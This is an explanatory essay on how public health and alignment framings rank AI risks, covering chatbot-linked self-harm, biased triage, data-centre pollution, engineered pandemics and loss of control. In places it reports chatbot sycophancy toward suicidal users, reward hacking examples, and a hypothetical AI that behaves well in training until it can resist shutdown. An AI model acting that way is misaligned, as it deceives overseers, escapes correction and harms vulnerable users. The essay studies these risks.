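# How a public health framing changes which AI risks are prioritized and funded

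## What are the two framings of AI risk?

The public health framing treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a hazard to whole populations, like tobacco smoke or polluted air. People who adopt it ask how much harm AI does, who bears that harm, and when governments should act before they have proof. The other framing comes from the alignment community, the researchers and funders who mainly worry that advanced AI may pursue goals people did not intend, or that someone may use it to cause a catastrophe. They ask which risks could lead to an irreversible disaster and whether more work would reduce those risks. The two groups tend to disagree about which AI risks should get attention and money first.

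### Frames, harms and risks

A frame is a way of describing a problem that picks out its cause, what counts as harm, what people should do about it, and who has to fix it. The idea comes from research on news and politics. In Robert Entman's 1993 account, which *(Un)Covering the COVID-19 Pandemic* applies to the crisis in Canada, a writer frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them stand out, which favours one cause, moral judgement or remedy over others. *Addressing the policy cacophony does not require more evidence*, an article on obesity policy, warns that advocates with rival frames can become more interested in promoting their own description than in finding the response that works.

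If a teenager tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and gets agreement instead of help, someone using the public health frame would ask how many teenagers talk to such chatbots, how many come to harm, and whether a rule would reduce that number. *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm* (Varma) describes one such rule, a 2025 California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An alignment researcher would look at how the developer trained the system. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) traces this kind of agreement to sycophancy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user wants to be true, which it says reinforcement learning, a common training method, produces. The researcher would then ask what the same fault might do in a more powerful system. Both accounts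 can be accurate, but the public health frame leads to health surveys and crisis protocols, while the alignment frame leads to research on training.

Near-term harm is harm from AI systems already in use, whether or not anyone has measured it. Much of it has not been measured, and *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) found no nationally representative survey that links people's use of AI to their health. Where measurements exist, epidemiologists can use them to calculate burden, the total loss of health in a population from a disease or hazard over a stated period. They often express burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness.

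Catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more. This cut-off is a convention; ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that scholars have no single precise definition of a global catastrophe. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people, so it was a catastrophe but came nowhere near extinction. The idea of ruined prospects is the more disputed part of the definition. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Critics object that most people alive today would not share his idea of what is desirable.

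### Five example risks

Five risks show where the framings agree and where they part.

- Self-harm linked to chatbots: some users, minors among them, disclose suicidal thoughts to companion chatbots, and several lawsuits allege that the conversations led people to kill themselves.
- Air pollution from powering data centres: AI raises the demand for electricity, and power stations that burn fuel to meet it release pollutants that people nearby breathe.
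- Biased medical triage: software that helps decide which patients get care first can underrate how ill some groups are, as one American algorithm did with Black patients because it used past spending on care as its measure of need.
- An AI-assisted pandemic: someone uses AI to design or modify a pathogen, which then spreads around the world.
- Loss of control over advanced AI: a system more capable than its makers pursues goals they did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

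The first three are near-term harms. The other two, the pandemic and loss of control, are catastrophic risks that may never happen. Of these, the pandemic is closer to ordinary public health work because health agencies already plan for natural outbreaks.

### The framings side by side

| | Public health framing | Alignment framing |
|---|---|---|
| What people count | Deaths, illness and disability in a population (the burden) | The chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and how far extra work would lower it |
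| Over what period | A stated period, often recent years | The coming decades or century, plus the future that a catastrophe would cut off |
| What evidence they accept | Health records, surveys, studies that follow people over time | Tests of AI systems, arguments about how such systems could fail, expert forecasts |
| Whether distribution matters | Yes, who bears the harm is part of the question | Less, since extinction would take everyone |
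| What they do under uncertainty | Act before proof where serious harm is plausible, and go on measuring | Work on a risk even at low probability if the loss would be large enough |

Individual authors depart from these tendencies. The two framings differ most on evidence. Parikh and colleagues want cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, and natural experiments, in which researchers compare health before and after a company changes its safety filters or a government passes a law. Both methods require that someone has already been harmed.

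Researchers cannot study human extinction from a record of past cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe the obstacles: some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and the worst scenarios often involve several disasters that worsen one another. Estimates therefore rely largely on expert judgement, and experts differ widely. One pair of researchers cited in the review judged the likelihood of human extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. In a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to AI causing extinction or something equally bad. An epidemiologist could fairly object that the survey only measures opinion, and an alignment researcher could fairly reply that no record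 of past cases will exist in time to act on.

The time period considered also matters, though its importance is easy to overstate. Some people who prioritize preventing extinction are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the lives of future generations. Others prioritize it because extinction would kill the eight billion people alive now.

Even if extinction would take everyone, there are still questions about how the risk is distributed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that some scholars object to talk of humanity as a single agent because it hides who creates a danger and who is only exposed to it. In these scholars' view, a few countries in the Global North build advanced AI, and the rest of the world shares the risk. Public health writers go further. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, treats inequity as itself a cause of ill health, so an unequal harm is worse than its average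 suggests.

### The extinction statement and the quarrel of 2023

The two framings came into public conflict in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the month. Four AI experts whose work the letter cited objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on language models, told the agency that overlooking the harm AI was already doing was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

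Her objection was about the cause of harm as well as timing. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed harm to what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems, and asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. The letter's supporters attributed it to the growing power of the systems. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another of the researchers cited, took a position that does not fit neatly into either camp. She argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war by influencing people's decisions, even without human-level intelligence.

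The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a global priority with other "societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 others. The organisers kept the text short so that experts who found such worries hard to voice could see how many colleagues shared them. But the statement gives no cause, probability or remedy beyond "mitigating", so readers had to supply their own.

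On the day the statement on AI extinction risk came out, a commentator in Fortune (2023) observed that a risk can be "societal-scale" without being existential, and worried more that AI would damage social bonds and young people's mental health, as social media had. A day later, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that the world already faced a pandemic, a nuclear threat over Ukraine and climate change. It added that if the industry leaders who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

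That argument is stronger against people who think disaster is imminent than against those who think it is some way off and that preparation takes years. The organisers' stated view was closer to the second. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, recalled that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and said it was "not too early" to build institutions for AI. He also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to deal with at the same time.

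The sharpest complaint was that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. A piece from the Oxford Internet Institute argued that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to people whom AI affects today, and that summer the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* on behalf of those who worry about both kinds of harm. They wrote that people can attend to two dangers at once, and that the dangers are connected because society will cope worse with every other threat if addictive algorithms damage mental health.

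Price and Connelly added a rule from safety engineering: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they send home very few who are in danger. Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough ceiling for AI. They did not say what would count as a flight, and the ceiling would be very different if it applied per model, per year or per century.

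Their reply also answers only part of the complaint. A person can hold two worries, but newspaper space, legislators' time and research budgets are limited. Whether attention to one worry leaves less of these for the other is an empirical question, and pointing out that both worries are reasonable doesn't answer it.

### Where the framings overlap

Public health agencies also use AI as a tool to analyse disease reports and plan vaccination campaigns. The comparison of framings concerns the danger AI poses, not how well it does these jobs. The distinction can blur with triage software, which can help a hospital while harming patients it wrongly ranks low. Parikh and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped emergency departments prioritise patients better, alongside the evidence of racial bias.

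Some people use both framings. Three weeks before the extinction statement, the BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* announced an article in which health professionals warned both of job losses and surveillance and of an "existential threat to humanity" from self-improving AI. Varma, an epidemiologist, is most concerned for now about chatbots and suicide, but he thinks health agencies must also prepare for rare catastrophes. Writing from the extinction side, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people who fear extinction should also talk about present harms, and Jan Brauner's research covers both the safety of AI systems and their use in public health. Some risks also fit both framings. Air pollution from data centres, which *Artificial intelligence's hidden environmental and public-health risks* (Domingo and Shomar, 2026) raises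 in discussing AI's energy demand and emissions, is plainly a public health matter, and an engineered pandemic concerns people on both sides.

A government or foundation that agrees all five risks matter must still decide how to spend its next million dollars. To do that, it would need a way to compare a suicide this year with a small chance of a catastrophe decades from now. The main question is whether one measure can rank all five risks, and whether anyone would use it to decide what to fund.

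Public health has had such a measure for years, and donors have not always followed it. The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman, whose work CMAJ describes, found that HIV/AIDS at one time received more than a third of donor funding for health while causing about 5 per cent of the disease burden in low- and middle-income countries. Pneumonia and diarrhoeal diseases killed millions more and received little. Shiffman argues that funding depends more on how advocates portray a disease than on how many people it kills. Donors might defend part of the gap, since HIV was spreading and one year's burden leaves out future deaths. That defence relies on a forecast, as does the case for spending on loss of control.

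## What do public health researchers say about AI?

Public health advice on AI comes from groups with different concerns. Some researchers study AI as a condition of everyday life that, like income or housing, makes people more or less healthy. Psychologists and mental health specialists focus more on chatbots and the people who confide in them. Another group, which includes leaders of the physicians' movement against nuclear war, wants doctors to treat the possible loss of control over advanced AI as a threat to health. All three groups talk about whole populations, but they would probably want donors to fund different things.

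### AI as a determinant of health

A determinant of health is a condition that affects people's health, such as their genes, habits, income or the air they breathe. Researchers have counted digital technology among these determinants for some years, and one review found 127 that had emerged or changed as life moved online. In their April 2026 paper, Parikh and colleagues argue that AI needs separate study. Broadband and electronic medical records carry existing information, whereas an AI system can produce new content, adapt it to each user during a conversation, and affect several parts of a person's life at once. It also changes whenever its maker updates the model, and users may not notice.

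Some public health researchers borrow a distinction from air pollution research to make AI measurable. Ambient pollution is the concentration in the air that a whole city shares, while personal exposure is what one resident takes in, which depends on where she goes and what she does. By analogy, ambient AI exposure comes from algorithms that act on people whether or not they choose to use AI, for instance by ranking search results, scoring credit applications or sorting patients in an emergency department. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot for advice. Biased triage is therefore an ambient exposure, since it can make someone who has never used ChatGPT wait longer in hospital, while self-harm linked to chatbots arises from personal exposure.

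Individual and ambient exposures to AI need different remedies. Teaching people about chatbots may change how they use them, but a patient can't opt out of a triage algorithm, so someone has to regulate the hospital or the supplier. The two kinds of exposure also need different studies. Researchers can follow individual chatbot users over time, but they have to compare whole places or periods to measure the effects of an ambient exposure. Comparing places is harder for AI than for pollution, because dirty air stays more or less where it is, while one model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. Parikh and colleagues hope that differences between national laws will provide some of the variation between places that researchers need.

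They describe four roles that AI could play in a causal study:

- Exposure: AI itself affects health, as when daily use of a companion chatbot changes a teenager's risk of depression.
- Confounder: AI influences both the behaviour under study and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent link between them. A study of social media and depression can go wrong in this way if it ignores the algorithm that chooses the posts.
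- Mediator: AI passes on the effect of something else. Richer people can pay for better AI tools, which may give them better health information and lead them to better decisions.
- Effect modifier: AI strengthens or weakens a relationship that already exists. Good diagnostic software might make a doctor's inexperience matter less.

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that they have little direct evidence that AI acts as a mediator or an effect modifier. Which role it plays still matters for policy, because if AI mostly passes on the effects of low income, a government could make the software fairer and leave the main cause of illness in place.

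Most existing experiments are too short to settle such questions. Researchers have tested whether an AI-written argument shifts people's views on a policy, or whether biased search suggestions change how they intend to vote, usually measuring the result soon afterwards. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. Such experiments may reveal a mechanism, but depression, or a habit of asking a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, would take much longer to develop. The most rigorous studies also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

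AI's effects are also hard to estimate statistically. Standard methods for estimating a causal effect assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own exposure, and that the exposure is the same for everyone who receives it. AI violates both assumptions. Algorithms that select posts learn from everybody's behaviour, so one teenager's use can change what her friends see. And two teenagers who talk to the same chatbot every day for a year will have had different conversations, so they will have received different treatments.

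The paper outlines a better study. Researchers would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs. They would then count how many developed a depressive episode, based on a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire for teenagers. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. This may not be enough, because teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to a chatbot for support, and heavy users would then do worse even if the chatbot did them no harm. Another problem is that the chatbot would probably change during the year.

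Researchers' work would also be easier if AI companies shared their usage records, which they now keep private. Drug makers have to monitor their products after launch and report to governments. Parikh and colleagues want comparable duties for AI companies, with independent audits and registries of exposure. They accept that the results might show that moderate use improves health and heavy use damages it, and they warn that the comparison with pollution could make ordinary use of AI look like a disease.

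Schmit and colleagues also call AI a determinant of health, but they write about how to govern it. They start from harm reduction, an approach best known for needle exchanges for people who inject drugs. It holds that a workable measure that reduces harm can be better than an ideal one nobody can put into practice. Many people's ideal for AI is a detailed statute, but technology changes faster than legislation. If lawmakers define AI by the systems they know, the definition soon goes out of date, and if they define it broadly enough to last, companies can't tell what the law requires.

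Schmit and colleagues would therefore begin with soft law, meaning standards and guidelines, often voluntary, that can change quickly. Companies can ignore soft law, so they would have governments attach legal rewards and penalties to the standards. American regulators already do something similar when they use the accreditation standards of the Joint Commission, an independent body, to help oversee hospitals. In 2023 the same team proposed licences that would write ethical standards into an AI system's terms of use and let a quasi-governmental regulator enforce them.

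The hospital example only partly supports their case. Accreditation matters to hospitals because regulators act on it, so such soft law still needs a statute behind it, and the original problem was that statutes are slow to pass. But legislators would need to pass this one only once, and experts could then revise the standards as the technology changed. This approach looks more promising for triage software, which hospitals buy and regulators can inspect, than for an AI developer that no regulator yet licenses.

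Schmit and colleagues also borrow from public health ethics. Medical ethics developed around doctors and their patients, or researchers and their volunteers, and relies heavily on individual consent. That works badly when one system affects a whole population. In 1991 an international council of medical science organisations conceded that traditional bioethics could not resolve the problems of studies involving groups. The World Health Organization later wrote guidance on disease surveillance that balanced the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance. Schmit and colleagues want people who govern AI to use the same principles when privacy conflicts with a public benefit. Under these principles, they argue, a correction that removes less of a model's bias may be better than one that removes more, if the remaining bias makes the outcome more equitable.

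Few people who write rules for AI have taken up these ideas so far. Schmit and colleagues cite a review of 638 soft-law frameworks in which Gutierrez and Marchant identified 78 themes. Five of the themes concerned health, and none focused on public health. This is good evidence that public health specialists had little part in the drafting, but weaker evidence that the frameworks neglect health, since a rule against discrimination can protect patients without mentioning them. Schmit and colleagues mention extinction only to introduce a different concern. They write that, short of "those apocalyptic scenarios", AI could do great and barely visible damage by widening inequalities in health.

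### Chatbots as a mental health hazard

Mental health specialists focus more narrowly on how generative AI affects people's mental health, and they express their concern more urgently. On 29 January 2026, more than 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and public policy met online to discuss these effects. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university group that advises WHO on governing AI in health, organised the meeting with WHO's support. TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* describes the aim as producing a first set of guidelines and a direction for research. WHO published the outcome on 20 March.

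WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports three recommendations from the participants. They wanted governments, health systems and industry to recognise the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and to include every generative AI product in their response. They wanted impact assessments to cover mental health and to track long-term outcomes, such as emotional dependence, as well as short-term clinical measures. They also wanted mental health experts and people who have lived with mental illness, including young people, to help design any AI tool meant for emotional support.

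The demand to include every product matters most for regulation. Many people seek comfort from general-purpose assistants that nobody designed or tested for that use, and a rule limited to therapy apps would miss them. But covering every product would also make the regulator's task much larger, because it would have to consider the mental health effects of software that most people use for work or shopping.

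These conclusions came from one workshop, and WHO issued them as a departmental update, which carries less weight than a formal guideline. WHO staff were measured in their comments. Sameer Pujari, who leads its work on AI, said that adoption had grown faster than investment in understanding the effects, and Kenneth Carswell of its mental health department spoke of minimising risks while maximising benefits. One participant asked for "independent investments to test these effects", which is close to what Parikh and colleagues want.

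Campaigners have played a larger part in the American effort. In February 2026 Fairplay (2026), a non-profit that seeks to protect children from technology companies, announced that it was joining a new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition planned to document the risks, inform product design and policy, and help clinicians recognise and treat conditions related to AI. By the autumn it had dropped "Harms" from its name. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), its other founders included the psychologists Zak Stein and Mitch Prinstein and the Center for Humane Technology, a group known for criticising social media.

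The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. Before the event the organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, spoke, as did Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after an intense relationship with chatbots. The coalition announced the outcome two days later in the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Participants had agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, which SmarterArticles lists:

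- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- identity and the control of emotions
- overreliance and dependency, including use that resembles addiction
- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

Hospital records of suicide attempts and coroners' records of deaths could provide some of the data on the first item. Most of the other items would need new surveys, and some, such as changes in a young person's sense of identity, may never appear as a diagnosis. The participants also agreed to share research infrastructure, keep a continuously updated review of the evidence and coordinate funding. Murthy argued that research and policy must together move faster than they did in response to social media.

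Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils, roughly ages 11 to 14, in one American state. SmarterArticles reports that over half used chatbots. Two to four children in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. These answers can't show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or lonely children are more likely to use chatbots, which is the selection problem that Parikh and colleagues describe.

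One partner of the conference was the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. In a 2025 statement it went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But in Chapel Hill the institute's head of state affairs, Dalia Hashad, talked about psychological harm. "We are in a public health emergency," she said, adding that even the companies did not understand the damage their products could do.

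Those two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if nobody understands the damage, nobody can yet say how large the emergency is. A public health official might reply that waiting for a full count would be a mistake when children are involved. Hashad's presence shows that an organisation from the alignment side will use the language of public health for present harms, but not that the institute has changed its priorities. People who fear extinction and people who fear for teenagers both want firmer control of the same companies, which is reason enough to share a platform. The institute's budget would be better evidence of its priorities.

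Clinicians have a related but separate agenda. In July 2026, *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a position paper on AI in mental health care by Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors. According to a summary by SmarterArticles, they asked for comparative trials, standard safety tests and adaptable regulation. Their questions are mostly about treatment, such as whether an AI tool helps patients and how a therapist's job should change. A health service could answer these questions well and still learn little about the much larger number of people who talk to a chatbot without seeing a clinician.

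### Catastrophic AI as a threat to health

In May 2023, five health professionals warned in *BMJ Global Health* of an existential threat from AI. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) start from determinants of health, as Parikh and Schmit later did. They describe three main ways that misusing existing kinds of AI could harm health: the control and manipulation of people, lethal autonomous weapons, and the loss of work. They also mention harms within medicine. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) highlighted one of their examples, an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them.

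The authors then turned to AI that could improve itself, and joined calls for a moratorium on its development until governments could regulate it properly. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reported that they compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s and warned that "the window of opportunity to avoid serious and potentially existential harms is closing". Two of them, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, were leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

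Federspiel and colleagues attribute much of the danger from AI to concentrated power, whereas alignment researchers look for the cause in a system's training. In the closing passage that the BMJ Group quoted, they named military and corporate interests as drivers of AI development, called for stronger democratic institutions, and wanted to "dilute power so that there are effective checks and balances". Their account of the cause is close to that of the researchers who objected to the 2023 pause letter, but their remedy is close to what the letter's signatories wanted.

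A moratorium is also very different from what Schmit and colleagues recommend. They worry that rigid rules will block useful applications in health, so they favour standards that can change with the technology. Such standards suit harms that a regulator can notice and correct. A moratorium makes more sense if the first failure might be irreversible. In that case a voluntary standard is a poor substitute, because a single developer who ignored it could cause the disaster. Which policy looks sensible therefore depends on how likely an irreversible failure is, and public health training does not provide an estimate of that probability.

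Armitage, a public health academic who wrote a 2025 article on the subject, focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking. He divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. Misuse includes cyberattacks that alter patients' records, false information that persuades people to refuse vaccines, and help with biological or other weapons. Misalignment, which also worries the alignment community, means that a system pursues unintended goals, and he thinks it could end in loss of control and human extinction. In his example, a system told to improve maternal health might forcibly sterilise people because preventing pregnancy would prevent deaths in childbirth.

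Armitage proposes an alliance of health professionals modelled on the physicians' movement against nuclear war. That movement won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for teaching the public what nuclear war would do to human health, arguing for disarmament and cooperating across political divides. He thinks a similar alliance could study AI's effects on health, work with AI researchers and advise governments. It could also explain abstract risks in terms of health consequences that politicians and the public would understand. He points out that doctors have the public's trust, experience of explaining risk and colleagues in every country.

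The nuclear precedent fits some AI risks better than others. When physicians described a nuclear war, the weapons already existed, and doctors had treated the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They could explain what the public most needed to understand, which was how a nuclear explosion would injure people. Public health specialists have comparable knowledge of an AI-assisted pandemic, since they know how infections spread and how hospitals become overwhelmed. But people disagree about whether an AI system would escape its makers' control at all, and doctors have no special knowledge of that. Armitage accepts that the risks of AI are less "immediately visceral" than nuclear explosions. An alliance of doctors could explain how bad a loss of control would be, but it would have to rely on AI researchers to estimate the likelihood.

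Some authors do not separate present and catastrophic harms. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) discusses insurance algorithms that discriminate against minorities and misaligned AI that threatens human existence in the same paragraph. He proposes a global treaty that would ideally ban the most harmful uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and regulate others, such as mass surveillance. He models it partly on WHO's tobacco convention and the pandemic agreement that countries were then negotiating. He cites the early years of HIV, when poor countries could not get medicines, as a warning about what happens without fair international rules. The treaty would address both kinds of harm, but he does not say which should come first if negotiators could win only part of it.

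### Which risks come first

| Approach | Risks its supporters put first | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a determinant of health (Parikh and colleagues; Schmit) | Biased decisions such as triage, and the slow effects of everyday use | Long-term studies, access to company data, adaptable standards with legal backing |
| Chatbots as a mental health hazard (WHO workshop; AI Psychological Research Coalition) | Crises, self-harm and dependence, especially among the young | Independent testing, crisis referral, attention to all generative AI |
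| Catastrophic AI as a health threat (Federspiel and colleagues; Armitage) | Loss of control, and weapons that AI makes possible, including engineered pathogens | A moratorium, regulation, an alliance of health professionals |

None of the researchers ranks air pollution from data centres first. This is odd, because it is the most conventional public health hazard of the five examples, and Parikh and colleagues took their whole framework from the study of air pollution. However, they use pollution only as a model for how to study algorithms. Schmit and colleagues come closer to addressing data centre pollution when they recommend One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected, but their examples are drug-resistant infections and disease surveillance.

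These researchers disagree partly because they come from different branches of public health. An epidemiologist looks for exposures that many people share, a child psychologist starts from the patients who are getting worse, and a physician from the disarmament movement is used to campaigning against a war that has not happened.

A broad definition of health makes it even harder to choose between the risks. Schmit and colleagues use the familiar definition of health as a complete state of physical, mental and social well-being. Loneliness, unemployment, a biased triage score and human extinction all count as health problems under that definition, so calling a risk a public health problem doesn't help rank it. Ranking the risks would require estimates of how much harm each one does or might do, how likely that harm is, and how much of it a given sum of money could prevent. Parikh, Schmit and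 Armitage do not offer such estimates for any of the five risks.

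## How do alignment researchers and funders rank risks?

Alignment researchers and their funders try to estimate risks even from events that have never happened. They multiply the harm a disaster would do by its probability, then ask how much of that expected harm extra money could prevent. By this method, loss of control over advanced AI and an AI-assisted pandemic usually rank above chatbot-linked self-harm, air pollution and biased triage.

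### Expected value and the three tests

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probability. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives therefore counts the same as the certain loss of 10. People who use expected value know that the 1 per cent risk will most likely kill no one, but they argue that a society facing many such risks will save the most people in the long run if it goes by the averages.

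Expected value measures the size of a risk, but a funder also needs to know its cost-effectiveness, the harm that an extra unit of spending would prevent. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and has supplied much of the money for AI safety, breaks this down into three tests:

- Scale: how much harm the problem would do, allowing for its probability.
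- Neglectedness: how little money and work already go into it. The first projects in a field are often the best ones, so an extra million tends to do more where few people have spent anything.
- Tractability: how much of the problem a given increase in effort would remove.

Multiplying the three factors gives the harm prevented per dollar. The example below uses invented numbers for a funder with $10 million to spend on one of two risks.

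| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens this decade | 90 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths (scale) | 90,000 | 10 million |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million (neglectedness) | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Share of expected deaths that each 1 per cent increase prevents (tractability) | 0.5 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
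| Expected deaths prevented | 450 | 20,000 |

Risk B ranks first because it is so large and so few people fund work on it, even though Risk A is 90 times as likely and people know much better how to reduce it. The order would reverse if the chance of Risk B were below about 1 in 4,400, or if extra work on Risk B were 45 times less useful than the table assumes.

The tests can also favour the more likely danger. Air pollution scores well on scale, but it has had regulators and research budgets for decades. Self-harm linked to chatbots probably causes fewer deaths, but it could score well on the other two tests because a crisis protocol is cheap and the field is new.

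### Why extinction comes first

Alignment researchers think precautions against extinction have to work the first time, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake. Societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. Hospitals, for example, can correct a biased triage algorithm for later patients, though not for those it has already harmed. Alignment researchers therefore consider it riskier to wait for better evidence about extinction than about a harm people can reverse.

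Irreversibility also changes how researchers rank catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* does not count a disaster as existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Toby Ord, whose estimates the paper uses, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 5 per cent but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, because he expects survivors to rebuild. He puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent, about three times his figure for engineered pandemics. To cause an existential catastrophe, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including people in remote places, whereas an AI system that had taken control might prevent any recovery.

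The argument that this could happen starts with ordinary training. Developers reward a system for certain results, and it sometimes gets the reward in a way they did not intend. Shulman and Thornley cite a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that learned to run to the right side of a video game's stage when its developers wanted it to reach a coin there. Developers could stop such systems and retrain them. But a much more capable system might work out that it would achieve its goal better if nobody could switch it off, and behave well in training until it was strong enough to resist.

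Surveys suggest that other people also see extinction as unlikely but unusually bad. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 AI risks. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The researchers concluded that governments should balance their efforts across all the risks. Under expected value, the right balance depends on how much less likely and how much worse the existential risks are. A risk with a tenth of the probability and a million times the harm should get more than an equal share.

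### Future generations and people alive now

The best-known argument for putting extinction first is based on the number of people who might live in the future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare human history to a novel that is still on its first page. If the future population could be enormous, those people's lives would be good, and a future with more good lives is better, then extinction would be far worse than any disaster that left survivors. Even a tiny reduction in its probability would then justify very large spending.

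Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use the argument that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many voters don't accept that claim. Voters would also soon remove a government that acted on it, because it would have to ask too much of people alive today. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to stay away from risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilization.

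Their alternative uses the methods by which American agencies already judge road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17 per cent chance of one over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On those figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then calculate what it would be worth to reduce that risk:

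1. A package of measures against all three dangers, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and AI safety research, would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. They assume it would lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
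4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting by 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test even if the government ignores future generations, because about 80 per cent of the years of life it would save belong to Americans already alive. The benefits to them are worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures, and their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

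The second step is the weakest. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They have no measurement to support this, and the package would fail their test if the true reduction in risk were below about 0.06 percentage points. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost. At the same valuation, that work would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can observe whether a research programme has achieved it. Shulman was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, when the 2024 working paper appeared.

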